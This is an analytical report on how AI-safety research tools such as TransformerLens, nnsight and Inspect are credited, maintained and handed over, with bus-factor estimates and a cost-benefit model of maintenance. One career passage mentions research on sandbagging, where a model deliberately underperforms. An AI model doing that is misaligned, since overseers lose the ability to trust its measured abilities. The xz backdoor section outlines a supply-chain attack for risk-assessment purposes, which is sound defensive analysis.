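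*The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) reports that only 65 percent of the articles in the 2016 sample mentioned any software. Of the 286 mentions, 43 percent were entirely informal, such as a name in the text, and readers could identify the specific version in just 5 percent of cases. Developers were partly to blame, since only 18 percent of the packages included a citation request. TransformerLens, SAELens, nnsight and Inspect all include one, so their users have less excuse for not citing them. Machine-learning researchers may also have different citation habits from biologists, which is another reason to want a count from the field itself.

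Brown and colleagues cite surveys from 2019 and 2022 in which scientists reported that people who contributed software were listed in the acknowledgements or got no credit at all. Holders of NSF software grants raised similar concerns at a meeting in August 2024. According to the meeting's report, *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC* (2025), they wanted research software engineers to be "coequal to research staff", with citations, stable careers and some freedom to seek their own funding. NSF also funds NDIF, so NDIF's engineers would benefit from such a policy. The attendees' views don't show how promotion rates for engineers compare with those for researchers.

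### Remedies

Software papers require the least change to the credit system, because they turn a tool into an ordinary publication. The *Journal of Open Source Software* reviews the software itself and publishes an article about it that researchers can cite like any other. Brown and colleagues offer some indirect support for this approach. Among people who mostly published software articles, those who always coded had an h-index 33 percent lower than those who never did, compared with 63 percent lower among people who mostly published preprints. But people who choose to write software articles may differ from other scientists in many ways, so the study can't show that the articles narrowed the gap.

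Writing such a paper takes time away from the tool, and its author list starts to go out of date as soon as it appears. A project can update the list by publishing again after a major change. TransformerLens 3.0 would have been a good occasion, with Meyer and Larson as natural first authors, but they would have had to write the paper while fixing the faults that users found in the new version.

Contributor-role statements list what each author of a paper did. Many journals use CRediT, a standard list of roles that includes software. Studies based on these statements find that first authors, who already get the most prominent place, usually do the programming. Brown and colleagues warn that the lists can reproduce existing hierarchies. The main drawback for a maintainer is that a statement normally covers only one paper's authors, and an engineer who keeps Inspect working for a hundred research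 teams is unlikely to be an author on any of their papers.

Releases with their own identifiers suit maintenance better than a single paper does. Developers can archive each release with Zenodo, a free repository supported by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo gives the release a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that still leads to it if its web address changes. Another DOI covers the software as a whole. Developers can add a new maintainer to the author list of the next release without changing the records of earlier ones. If they add a `CITATION.cff` file to the repository, GitHub displays a button that produces the reference.

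The developers still have to decide who counts as an author. The *Primer* recommends including people who made a meaningful contribution to the software itself, such as testing, packaging or sustained maintenance. Many projects list all contributors in one file and choose a smaller group for the citation. Meyer and Larson would clearly qualify by the *Primer*'s criteria, and adding their names to the TransformerLens reference would take a few minutes.

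Inspect has both a citation file and a Zenodo record, but they give its maintainers little credit. The file lists the institute as the only author. The record, *Inspect AI* (2024), has a single version, dated 10 May 2024, which contains a white paper instead of the code, so a researcher who used one of the 11 releases from October 2026 can't cite that release through Zenodo.

Archiving releases by hand would be tedious at that pace. The workshop that Van-Lane and colleagues describe produced a template that automatically archives each release, creates a DOI, updates the citation file and prompts new contributors for their details. The template could work well for Inspect if AISI were willing to name individuals.

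There is little evidence that identifiers such as DOIs change researchers' behaviour. *The software space of science* (2026) reports that attempts to standardise software citation have not taken hold evenly across disciplines, and that people still usually refer to a repository by its web address. The suggested references for TransformerLens, SAELens and Inspect all use web addresses, without a version number or DOI. Some databases are also an obstacle. Astronomy's main one handles software citations well, according to Van-Lane and colleagues, but Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and Scopus focus on articles. Van-Lane and colleagues call their own proposals "hypotheses about what will work" and ask adopters to measure the results.

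Van-Lane and colleagues think journal editors have the most power to change citation habits, because they can require proper software citations before publishing a paper. Editors have less control in AI safety, where much work first appears as a preprint or blog post. Van-Lane and colleagues also suggest that preprint servers could flag papers that name software without listing it in the references, which might reach more of the field.

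The remaining remedy is to give engineers jobs in which promotion doesn't depend on publishing papers. Northeastern University already employs some of NDIF's staff as research software engineers. *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (2026) uses Princeton University as a case study in creating job grades for research software engineers. A case study of one university can show others how to set up the grades, but it can't show whether engineers do better there than they would have elsewhere.

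Few universities seem to have done much to credit software work in hiring and promotion. *Institutional Policy Pathways for Supporting Research Software* (2025) compares a database of institutional policies with the wider range of national and international initiatives. The database suggests that institutions support software staff less in hiring and promotion than the initiatives would lead one to expect. Evaluation methods exist, such as CDUR, which considers how people use and share software as well as how they cite it. Van-Lane and colleagues judge that most institutions still give software little weight in promotion, and they add that there is no standard way to present its impact on a CV.

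### Public code as evidence

Some engineers may not need formal research credit, because anyone can read an open-source maintainer's code and the discussion of each change. Employers can see how the maintainer responds to criticism, explains decisions and deals with impatient users, which a citation count doesn't show. For a job such as running METR's Inspect deployment, a record of good contributions to Inspect would be strong evidence. Funders can use similar evidence, such as the repository count that a supporter cited in favour of Meyer's Manifund appeal.

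Van-Lane and colleagues want software to be cited better, but they also recommend that institutions consider downloads, GitHub stars, copies of the repository, and the number of other packages that depend on the software. They point out that citation counts lag behind use by months or years and undervalue important tools with few users.

Download and star counts have faults too. Ecosyste.ms recorded 1,939,719 downloads of Inspect in one month around September 2025, when the project had 1,281 stars. Automated testing systems often download a package again every time they run, so the number of users that month was probably a tiny fraction of the downloads. Both counts also cover the whole project, so they don't distinguish Allaire, who opened hundreds of pull requests, from someone who once corrected a spelling mistake.

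Counts of individual contributions are fairer, but they favour people who write code over people who review it. Over the year to about September 2025, Inspect's pull requests closed in about 21 hours on average, which suggests that the maintainers were attentive, although they also opened many of the requests themselves. The figures for who opened each request don't show who reviewed it.

AI coding tools make this problem worse. When Claude drafts dozens of TransformerLens adapters in a single pull request, an employer can learn little about someone's skill from the number of lines or commits in their name. Larson's comments on the Jacobian lens code, which went through three rounds of changes, are better evidence of his judgement. They are public, but an employer has to know where to look and take the time to read them. There seems to be no study of how often AI safety employers read such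 comments or how they weigh them against a publication list.

The value of a citation also depends on where an engineer wants to work next. Someone who moves from AISI to METR may never need one. Someone who applies for a doctorate, a university research post or a research grant will probably meet assessors who look for papers first. NDIF's engineers also depend on citations because their university project will need a new award after April 2028, and citations help the team show funders that researchers use its work.

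## Overload, handover and turnover

TransformerLens has had four lead developers in about three and a half years. Citations still credit the first two, and the code still reflects decisions each of them made. It is the only one of these tools with a public record of several handovers.

### Four maintainers at TransformerLens

| Primary maintainer | Start | How the person came to the job |
|---|---|---|
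| Neel Nanda | August 2022 | Wrote the library |
| Joseph Bloom | By early 2024 | Took over from Nanda |
| Bryce Meyer | April 2024 | Bloom asked him at the end of March |
| Jonah Larson | February 2026 | Followed Meyer's redesign from summer 2025 and contributed code from that autumn |

The two most recent handovers went very differently. Meyer started the job a few days after his conversation with Bloom. Besides the renamed parts that led him to version 2.0, he found a file of almost 3,000 lines containing 18 classes, ordered only by putting the least dependent first. He gave each class its own file. In late May 2024, seven weeks after he started, the repository still had 78 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms.

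Larson worked on the code for several months before he became responsible for it, and he could still ask Meyer questions while he finished version 3.0. He also inherited written rules. In 2024 Meyer had announced that version 3.0 would drop two outdated features, and Larson removed both in April 2026. He applied Meyer's definition of a major version and arranged his plans under the same three time frames. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap between maintainers, because the project Larson took over was also tidier and better documented.

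Meyer's reasons for giving up the main role are not public. Larson's announcement mentions only Meyer "needing to take a step back", which could mean a new job, family commitments, tiredness or a wish to do something else. A TransformerLens front page from June 2026 lists both men as maintainers, so Meyer has not left altogether.

Both successors came through personal contacts. The idea of Meyer taking over came up while he was chatting with Bloom, and Larson had worked with Meyer on several complex projects in an earlier job. Larson had a decade of experience in commercial software and, like Meyer, did not come from research. Personal contacts are a reasonable way to find someone trustworthy, but the departing maintainer has to know a capable engineer who is free.

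### How many people each tool could lose

A project's bus factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave nobody able to maintain it. The name refers to how many developers would have to be hit by a bus for that to happen. Researchers can't observe the number directly, so they estimate it from records of who wrote the code.

In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Avelino, Passos and colleagues assigned each file in a project to the developers who had done most of the work on it. They then removed the most prolific developers one at a time until more than half the files had no remaining author. The number removed is the project's bus factor, which was one or two for 65 percent of the 133 popular GitHub projects they studied.

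Repeating this for the AI safety tools would require their full commit histories. Ecosyste.ms has no commit statistics for nnsight or Inspect, but it does count pull requests, which allow a rougher estimate. Rank the people by the number of pull requests they opened, *p*₁ ≥ *p*₂ ≥ …, and let *P* be the total. The estimate is the smallest *k* for which

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ > *P* / 2.

Inspect has 1,580 pull requests in the ecosyste.ms count, excluding 33 opened by bots. Allaire and the account dragonstyle opened 63 percent of the 1,580, so the estimate is two. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, however. With a threshold of three quarters, the estimate rises to seven, because the remaining work is spread thinly among other contributors.

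The TransformerLens figures are worse. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats* covers 102 pull requests, 43 of them Meyer's. He and the next two contributors, with five and four, opened just over half, so the estimate is three. But Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bryce13950 issue stats*, its page for Meyer's account, lists 270 pull requests from him in that repository, so the first count missed at least 227. If his total were 270 and everyone else's stayed at 59, he would have opened 82 percent and the estimate would be one. That share is too high, since the index probably missed other people's pull requests too. The answer for late 2025 is between one and three, and it was probably close to one before Larson started contributing.

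There is too little data to do this for nnsight, so the three software engineers on its staff list are a better guide.

| Tool | Estimate | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 1 to 3 | Incomplete pull-request counts, 2025 | Low |
| nnsight and NDIF | 3 at most, without retraining others | Engineers on the staff list, 2026 | Low |
| Inspect | 2 | 1,580 pull requests, to September 2025 | Moderate for who writes the code, low for who could maintain it |

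These numbers are based on who opened pull requests, which is an imperfect measure of who can maintain a project. The count treats a spelling correction and a redesign as equal, ignores people who mostly review, and includes people who left long ago. In the summer of 2025, it would also have completely missed Larson, who took charge half a year later. A low number therefore means that few people currently know most of the code, and others may be able to learn it if they have time.

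Engineers who understand a tool also need access to release it. Two accounts could publish Inspect to the Python package index in September 2025, so the bus factor for releases was two even if dozens of engineers at AISI, METR and Apollo understood the code. The index lists four maintainer accounts for TransformerLens, which evidently belong to Meyer, Nanda, Bloom and the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy. If Meyer had disappeared in 2025, somebody could probably still have given a successor access. Outsiders can't check this, though, since TransformerLensOrg, the GitHub organisation that owns the code, displayed no public members in a copy from May 2024.

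Bus factors also don't account for people leaving together. If two maintainers each have a one-in-three chance of leaving in a given year and decide independently, the chance that both leave is one in nine. If the same grant pays them both and they would leave mainly because it ended, the chance is closer to one in three. The three NDIF engineers share an employer and an award that runs out in April 2028, so NDIF is more exposed than a count of three suggests. The Inspect developers are split between a government institute and a nonprofit, which gives the project some protection.

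### What usually happens when the main developers go

In *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues followed 1,932 popular GitHub projects. In 315 of them (16 percent), all the developers who made up the bus factor had stopped contributing. New core developers took over 128 of these projects (41 percent), and the rest did not recover.

In a follow-up survey of people who had rescued a project, most said they had known it was at risk when they began. Their main motive was that they used the software themselves, and their most common obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. Maintainers can easily arrange that permission in advance, but it may be impossible to get later if the only person who can grant it has stopped answering email.

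The survival rate probably understates these tools' chances. METR and Apollo employ engineers who already fix Inspect, and both would lose a great deal if it stopped working, so those engineers could plausibly take over its maintenance on paid time. TransformerLens also has many users, but more of them are students and independent researchers, who may not have paid time for maintenance. NDIF would need someone to supply the machines as well as a willing volunteer.

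Projects also stop for reasons other than departures. In *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) asked the maintainers of 104 popular abandoned projects why they had stopped. The most common reason was displacement by a competitor (27 projects), followed by obsolescence (20), lack of time (18) and lack of interest (18). If researchers moved from TransformerLens to nnsight because it suited them better, the right response might be to let them, whatever TransformerLens's bus factor.

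### Unpaid work, stress and quitting

The World Health Organization defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It involves exhaustion, growing distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a sense of getting less done. Someone who is busy, or who decides after two years to do something else, isn't necessarily burned out.

The most cited figures on maintainers come from Tidelift, a company that sold software support to businesses and paid maintainers from the proceeds. In its 2024 *State of the Open Source Maintainer Report*, which surveyed more than 400 maintainers, 60 percent described their work as unpaid, and the same proportion had quit a project or considered quitting one. In the 2023 edition, 22 percent had quit and 36 percent had considered it. Among those who had quit or considered it, more than half cited other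 demands on their time, about half cited a loss of interest, and 44 percent cited burnout.

Tidelift had a commercial interest in showing that maintainers need money, and people with complaints may be more willing to answer its survey. "Considered quitting" is also a low bar, since many people with good jobs have considered leaving them. I trust the ranking of the reasons more than the percentages.

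The maintainers of these tools mostly have salaries or grants, so the figure for unpaid work does not apply to them, but their workload can still outgrow their hours. The autumn 2025 contract for Inspect Evals cut the team's capacity by a fifth from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people, partly because the UK AI Security Institute now included 20 percent value-added tax in the total. The team wanted to double its capacity at the time.

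Response times are another rough sign of overload. The incomplete TransformerLens index gives an average of 16 days to close a pull request, compared with about one day for Inspect. Slow replies can also mean careful review, but a two-week wait is much the same for an outside contributor whatever the cause. None of this is evidence that anyone on these projects has burned out, and there seems to be no survey of burnout among them.

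### The xz backdoor

The xz case is the standard warning about what an exhausted maintainer may do to get help. xz is a compression tool that most Linux systems include, and Lasse Collin had maintained it for many years, largely alone and without pay. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the case from public mailing lists and code records.

In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches. In 2022 other accounts, about which little is known, complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to appoint another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". He gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

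Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden most of it in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the release archives but not in the public repository. On affected systems, it let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the compromised versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

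Among AI safety tools, the social part of this applies fairly well to TransformerLens, which passed from one lead maintainer to the next by private agreement. The most important difference between Larson and Jia Tan is that Meyer had known and worked with Larson before he touched the code. A maintainer with no such acquaintance left to ask would have to judge a stranger by the quality of their patches, and Jia Tan's early patches were good.

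The technical part applies more to Inspect. An attacker would gain little from a researcher's laptop running GPT-2, but Inspect handles access keys for many model providers, and organisations use it to test models before release. The sandbox confines code that the model writes but not Inspect's own code, so a malicious release would run with the evaluator's permissions. The team publishes a new version every few days, which makes it hard for anyone to check each one. However, several organisations read the code, and AISI's own engineers need security clearance.

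### The retirement of Ingress NGINX

In November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that it would retire Ingress NGINX, a widely used component that directs web traffic to software running on a Kubernetes cluster. Tabitha Sable wrote in *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) that the project would provide best-effort maintenance until March 2026 and release no fixes after that, even for security faults.

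For years only one or two people developed the Kubernetes component, in their evenings and at weekends. In 2024 they announced plans to wind it down and build a replacement with help from others, but few people came forward and the replacement never got far. Some of the component's flexible features also became security risks that were hard to remove. In January 2026 two of the Kubernetes project's governing committees said that about half of all cloud-native systems used it.

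Ingress NGINX is the better guide to what might happen to the tools in this field. Nobody attacked it, and it had far more users than TransformerLens is likely to have, many of them companies with engineers to spare. Few of those companies supplied anyone to help, even after a public appeal. Each could reasonably expect another to do it. Counting the repositories that depend on a tool, as Meyer's supporters did, shows how much people would lose without it but gives a funder very little evidence of whether they will help.

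The consequences of retiring a tool depend on the tool. Existing copies of Ingress NGINX still work, but running them on the public internet without security fixes is dangerous. A researcher who stays on an old version of TransformerLens takes a much smaller risk and can keep studying old models indefinitely. If TransformerLens were retired, it would gradually become less useful as new models appeared that it couldn't load.

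Without maintenance, Inspect would break sooner, since model providers change their interfaces every month. Four months' notice would be tight for Apollo, which has built all its new evaluations on Inspect. If NDIF shut down, remote experiments would stop the same day, and people with small machines would have no old version to use instead.

### Coding agents and the people who review their work

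AI coding tools let someone who barely knows a project produce a plausible change in minutes, but the maintainer still has to read it. In *AI-Assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing Maintenance Burden*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) measured how GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, affected open-source projects. Total output rose, mostly because less experienced contributors produced more, but the code needed more rework. Core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less of their own.

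The study covers a period when Copilot mainly completed lines of code, before agents could write whole pull requests. It is observational, so some of the change may have other causes. Still, its findings match what happened at TransformerLens in 2026, when one pull request contained dozens of adapters and review became the slow step.

The best record of the problem with security reports comes from curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's reward programme for security reports at the end of January 2026. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. In earlier years more than 15 percent of reports were genuine, but from 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. That drop raised the number of reports the team had to read to find one real fault from fewer than seven to more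 than 20. A fabricated report can also take longer to disprove than an honest mistake.

Stenberg has also received useful AI-assisted reports. In autumn 2025 a researcher named Joshua Rogers used AI tools to search curl for faults and sent in a long list, which led to about 50 fixes. Rogers had checked the output and understood it. By the following spring Stenberg was describing a flood of reports that were often good but took him hours a day. Better models may therefore solve the quality problem without reducing the workload, because maintainers can dismiss imaginary faults but have to deal with real ones.

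Pull requests written with agents do reasonably well when a person supervises them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8 percent, 54.9 percent of those without further changes. The sample includes only contributors who disclosed using the tool. They may be more careful than average, and many probably already belonged to the project.

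It is less clear whether agents save maintainers time on their own work. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks in repositories they knew well. When the developers could use AI tools, they took 19 percent longer, although they believed they had been faster. In a follow-up published in February 2026, developers from the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower, and newly recruited ones were 4 percent faster. METR thinks these results understate the benefit, because some developers refused to submit tasks that they might have had to do without AI. The models have improved a lot since the first trial, so its slowdown is weak evidence of what Larson gains from Claude now.

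Projects have chosen quite different rules:

- Gentoo, a version of Linux, has banned contributions made with AI tools since 2024.
- LLVM, which supplies the machinery behind many programming languages, accepts them if a person has read the code and can answer questions about it. It forbids agents that post without a human's approval.
- tldraw, a drawing tool, began closing pull requests from outsiders automatically in January 2026.
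- GitHub added settings a month later that let any project turn off pull requests or accept them only from chosen collaborators.

A ban on AI-written code is hard to enforce, since a careful contributor's AI-written code looks like anyone else's. It would also make no sense for TransformerLens, whose maintainers publish instructions for agents. The rule at Inspect Evals is close to LLVM's, and it seems the best fit for these tools because it makes the person who benefits from a change check it first. Refusing outside contributions would save the maintainers time, but it would also remove the route by which Larson became a maintainer.

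No one seems to have counted the AI-written pull requests these projects receive, or the hours maintainers spend on them. A rough count of the pull requests is possible in some cases, since Claude is often named as a co-author.

### Comparing the safeguards

Moving the code out of a personal account takes very little effort. TransformerLens began under Nanda's name and nnsight under Fiotto-Kaufman's, and both now belong to organisations on GitHub. Inspect has always been in an institutional account, which carries the initials of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. The account is still in use, although the government abolished the department nine months before the repository was created. Moving the code doesn't settle who controls the package index, the website and the keys to any paid services. Somebody should hold a second set of credentials for each, and the project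 should remove access from people who no longer need it, since an attacker could take over any dormant account.

Written procedures take almost as little work. Meyer's rules for versions, branches and tests helped his successor two years later. nnsight has a contributor guide, but Ecosyste.ms found no governance file for it or for Inspect. A maintainer could write a page in a day explaining how to publish a release, who can approve one and whom to contact if the lead maintainer is unreachable. A published process for adding maintainers would have spared Collin part of his dilemma, because it is easier to defend to impatient strangers than a personal decision.

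Documents don't convey a maintainer's judgement, such as why they refused a feature that users keep requesting. A new maintainer learns this better by working alongside the old one for a while. At Meyer's reported stipend of $7,500 a month, a two-month overlap would add about $15,000 to the cost of a handover. A funder who has already paid $90,000 for a year's work might consider that good value. But a maintainer usually has to give notice before anyone can pay for the overlap, and a stipend that is about to expire leaves no time for it.

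A permanent second maintainer solves the timing problem. Half-time work at the same rate would cost $45,000 a year. The second maintainer could also review the lead's changes. Meyer's 332 pull requests on GitHub drew an average of 0.11 comments each. That figure probably leaves out comments on individual lines, but it is consistent with one person writing and merging many changes with little discussion. A second maintainer adds little resilience if both people depend on one grant with one end date, so it would be better to stagger their funding.

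Maintainers can reduce the work by narrowing a project's scope instead of adding people. TransformerLens handed its sparse-autoencoder code to SAELens, and Inspect Evals replaced new submissions with a register. In both cases, some of the work moved to other people, who may do it less well or not at all. But a lead maintainer who is short of time can narrow the scope without asking a funder, and doing so early is easier than rescuing the project later.

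Planned retirement is for tools that nobody will take on. The maintainers set a date, name an alternative, fix the worst faults and leave a last version that people can install. TransformerLens is doing this on a small scale with `HookedTransformer`, which will keep working throughout version 3. After looking for help for a year, the Ingress NGINX developers gave four months' notice of the final stage, and users complained that four months was too short. A year would be more reasonable for a research library, because a doctoral student may be halfway through experiments that use it.

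The half-time second maintainer looks like the best use of $50,000 for TransformerLens, better than another redesign or a larger stipend for one person. Inspect has more engineers but lacks a written statement of who has authority over the code and its releases. NDIF's three engineers can cover for one another during an illness or after a resignation. Their main risk is the end of the award, which no internal arrangement will fix.

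## Getting into the work and moving on

The kind of personal contact that brought Meyer and Larson to TransformerLens also shaped the careers of other people who built these tools.

### How people came to the tools

Meyer's earlier work ranged from embedded computing (software inside devices) to API design (how programs communicate). He had been moving towards machine learning for a couple of years when Bloom approached him, and he told users that he would bring "a bit of an outsider's perspective". Larson learned about interpretability from Meyer.

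Bloom studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne. In an older profile, he describes himself as an independently funded research engineer and one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, and says he led the career development programme at ARENA. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, Nanda mentored him at MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with established researchers. Each of the library's last three lead maintainers therefore had a personal tie to the one before.

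Allaire started from a much stronger position. Husain introduces him as the founder of RStudio (now Posit), which makes a popular programming environment for data analysis and many of the packages used with it. He had spent years making tools for researchers who write code but aren't software engineers, and Inspect's users need something similar. Few people could arrive at a government institute on sabbatical and have their framework adopted there, so his route is hard to copy.

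None of NDIF's engineers seems to have published an account of how they got the job. Fiotto-Kaufman probably wrote nnsight in or around David Bau's laboratory, and his post grew out of that work. The library began in his personal GitHub account, and he belongs to the GitHub organisations of both NDIF and the laboratory. Ripa and Belfki also joined early, since they co-wrote the 2024 preprint, which came out in the year the federal award began.

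Finding people this way misses equally good candidates in places like Lagos or Warsaw, who would not have heard that the job was open. But the maintainers have tried to make themselves easy to reach. Meyer invited anyone who used the library, from beginners to experts, to book a conversation with him, and Larson has done the same. Meyer also told newcomers to start by reading the report that shows which parts of the code had no tests and writing a good test for one of them, which they could do without an introduction.

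Starting as an unpaid contributor takes free time. Anthony Duong worked on Inspect for five months before anyone paid him, and few people with rent or children can do that. Volunteer cohorts like those at Inspect Evals take less time, but they last only five weeks. For a newcomer without savings, a salaried job may be a more realistic way in.

### What employers ask for

AISI and Northeastern University have advertised posts that involve these tools, and their requirements differ more than the work does.

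| Post | Experience | Degree | Machine-learning knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Core Technology engineer | No minimum, junior to staff level | None listed | Optional |
| Northeastern, research software engineer (2024) | 1–2 years as a software engineer | Bachelor's | Language models, PyTorch internals |
| Northeastern, principal research software engineer (2024) | 6 or more years at staff level | Master's | Language models, PyTorch internals |

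AISI selects mainly on coding, communication and teamwork, and encourages people to apply even if they lack some of its other preferred experience. It may be able to hire applicants of any nationality, but it strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which may be an obstacle for recent arrivals in Britain. Staff can also work from government offices in several other cities, including Cardiff, Edinburgh and Salford.

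For the junior post, Northeastern University wanted "deep experience" in machine learning and in methods of interpretability research, plus one or two years as a software engineer. Hardly anyone has both, except recent students from the few laboratories that do this research. The job also required building scheduling, quotas and authentication independently, which is a lot to ask of someone two years into a career. Employers often advertise for more than they expect to get, so a good engineer without the research background might still have had a chance.

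The principal post has stricter requirements. Northeastern University asked for more than six years as a staff engineer or scientist and a master's degree in artificial intelligence, computer science or an equivalent subject. If "staff" means the grade above senior engineer, as it usually does in software companies, the experience requirement implies well over ten years in total. Bloom, whose degrees are in computational biology and statistics, might not have met the degree requirement, although he had maintained a library that does much the same job as nnsight. When Meyer and Larson introduced themselves to users, they gave their years of experience and neither mentioned a degree.

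None of the three posts requires publications, so engineers whose work earns few citations can still be hired. Judging by his public work, Larson would fit AISI's criteria well. For the Northeastern post, bug fixes in nnsight would be better evidence than a certificate that an applicant has learned PyTorch's internals. The university asked only for a CV and a cover letter, so the applicant would need to mention the fixes there.

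### Where people went next

Bloom's career after maintaining tools is the best documented. He co-founded Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for AI safety research, and now heads model transparency at AISI. MATS describes his field there as the overlap between interpretability, the risk of losing control of AI systems, and monitorability (how well people can oversee what a model is doing). His team recently published research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

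Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* traces part of this path to a $25,000 grant in July 2023, when Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months. The money supported him for another six months, and he used it to release SAELens and work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The same regrantors gave Neuronpedia its first outside funding, $2,500. Neuronpedia was a game at the time but later became research infrastructure that, according to Manifund, DeepMind and Anthropic use.

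However, Bloom was doing research the whole time, publishing papers and mentoring junior researchers. His career therefore shows that maintaining a library for a while need not prevent someone from getting a research post, but not that it leads to one.

Nanda wrote in 2025 that he had not been involved in TransformerLens for a while, though he still finds funding for it. Meyer gave up the lead role without saying publicly what he would do next. Allaire is now at Meridian Labs and still works with his former hosts at UK AISI, with whom Meridian built Inspect Scout. Fiotto-Kaufman was still at NDIF in 2026.

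These five people are easy to trace because they did well. Manifund chose its examples after it knew how they had turned out, and argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". An engineer who maintained a library for a year, ran out of money and went back to a job at a bank would probably not appear in a fundraising post. The two grants total $27,500, about half a percent of the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had given away.

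A better test would be to list everyone who had, say, at least ten pull requests merged into TransformerLens by the end of 2023 and find out what each was doing three years later. The names are public and many of the people have professional profiles, but nobody seems to have done this.

### The case for saving other people's time

An engineer who could do either research or maintenance has to decide which is worth more. Meyer's argument for maintenance is that his expertise could make researchers more efficient, "so they can get to the more important tasks they need to complete". Maintenance saves many people a little time each, and the total may exceed what the maintainer could have done alone.

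A rough calculation shows when this is true. Maintenance beats a research project of the same length when

*N* × *h* × *s* > *T* × *r*.

*N* is the number of researchers who use the tool, *h* is the number of hours the maintenance saves each of them during the period, and *s* is the share of that saving that nobody else would have provided. *T* is the number of hours the engineer works, and *r* is the value of an hour of the engineer's research compared with an average hour of the users' research.

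Suppose the project would take six months, or about 850 hours, and that half the saving depends on this particular engineer, so *s* is 0.5. Each user must then save at least this many hours over the six months:

| Active users | Engineer's research worth half the average | Equal to the average | Three times the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.7 hours | 3.4 hours | 10.2 hours |
| 100 | 8.5 hours | 17 hours | 51 hours |
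| 20 | 42.5 hours | 85 hours | 255 hours |

The count of more than 500 repositories cited in support of Meyer's Manifund appeal is only a rough guide to *N*, since some repositories are surely abandoned and some users never publish their code. If 100 people are active, an engineer of average research ability has to save each of them about two working days in six months. That seems plausible for users who would otherwise have to make an unsupported model work, but unlikely for those who rerun old GPT-2 experiments.

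The choice depends heavily on the engineer. Someone like Meyer, who has long experience in software and none in research, belongs in the left-hand column at first and has a strong case for maintenance. A researcher with an unusually good idea belongs in the right-hand column, or outside the table's range, because a few projects matter far more than the rest. The value of *s* matters as much. If a capable successor is waiting, *s* might be 0.1, which makes every figure in the table five times larger. If nobody else can take over the project, *s* approaches 1 and the figures halve.

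Mistakes are multiplied in the same way. If 500 users each lose two hours to a careless release, that is 1,000 hours, more than the maintainer worked in the whole six months. This is a good reason for Larson to keep the old hook names working, despite the effort.

Hours saved are also an incomplete measure. Correcting the rotary base for Llama 3.1 saved nobody time, and probably took up some people's time if they reran their experiments, but it stopped users from drawing conclusions from wrong activations. An hour saved for a student working through a tutorial is worth less to the field than one saved for a team testing an unreleased model.

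Nobody seems to have measured *h* for any of these tools. In April 2026 Larson announced an open-ended survey of TransformerLens users. Asking them how long their last experiment would have taken without the library would give a first estimate, though people are bad at estimating how long work they didn't do would have taken.

### When users can build their own tools

The hours saved depend on what users would do otherwise, and their alternatives improved a good deal in 2026. Some users wrote their own tools. The developers of vLLM Lens, whose code is in the same British government account as Inspect, did so because they wanted to study very large models and found the existing tools too limited or too slow.

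*vLLM Lens* reports a test that timed a 30-billion-parameter model generating 1,000 answers while the activations of one layer were saved. The paper's tool was 8 times faster than running Hugging Face's software directly, 11 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version and 45 times faster than TransformerLens, though it may have benefited from being tuned on the same computing cluster. In a provisional test, a draft version of nnsight matched it on one processor and was 1.9 times slower on four. Even so, anyone running this experiment would have lost time by choosing TransformerLens, however well Larson maintained it.

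Neuronpedia went further and replaced the engine behind its whole website. Lin (2026) announced the new engine, interp-engine, in *Introducing*. Neuronpedia built it from scratch on top of vLLM with "carefully directed and validated AI assistance". It gives researchers 34 standard hook points across different model designs. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's software on DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

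Both cases weaken the argument that users need an existing tool. They are weaker evidence against the need for shared tools. Both teams published the tools they built, so there were four libraries instead of two, and Lin expects Neuronpedia to keep supporting new models.

Coding agents may change the calculation more. For a simple experiment on a small model, an agent can attach a hook to Hugging Face's code in minutes, and the researcher avoids any errors in a library's own version of the model. If agents cut the time a library saves each user from 17 hours to three, the average engineer in the calculation above would need about 570 active users to break even, up from 100.

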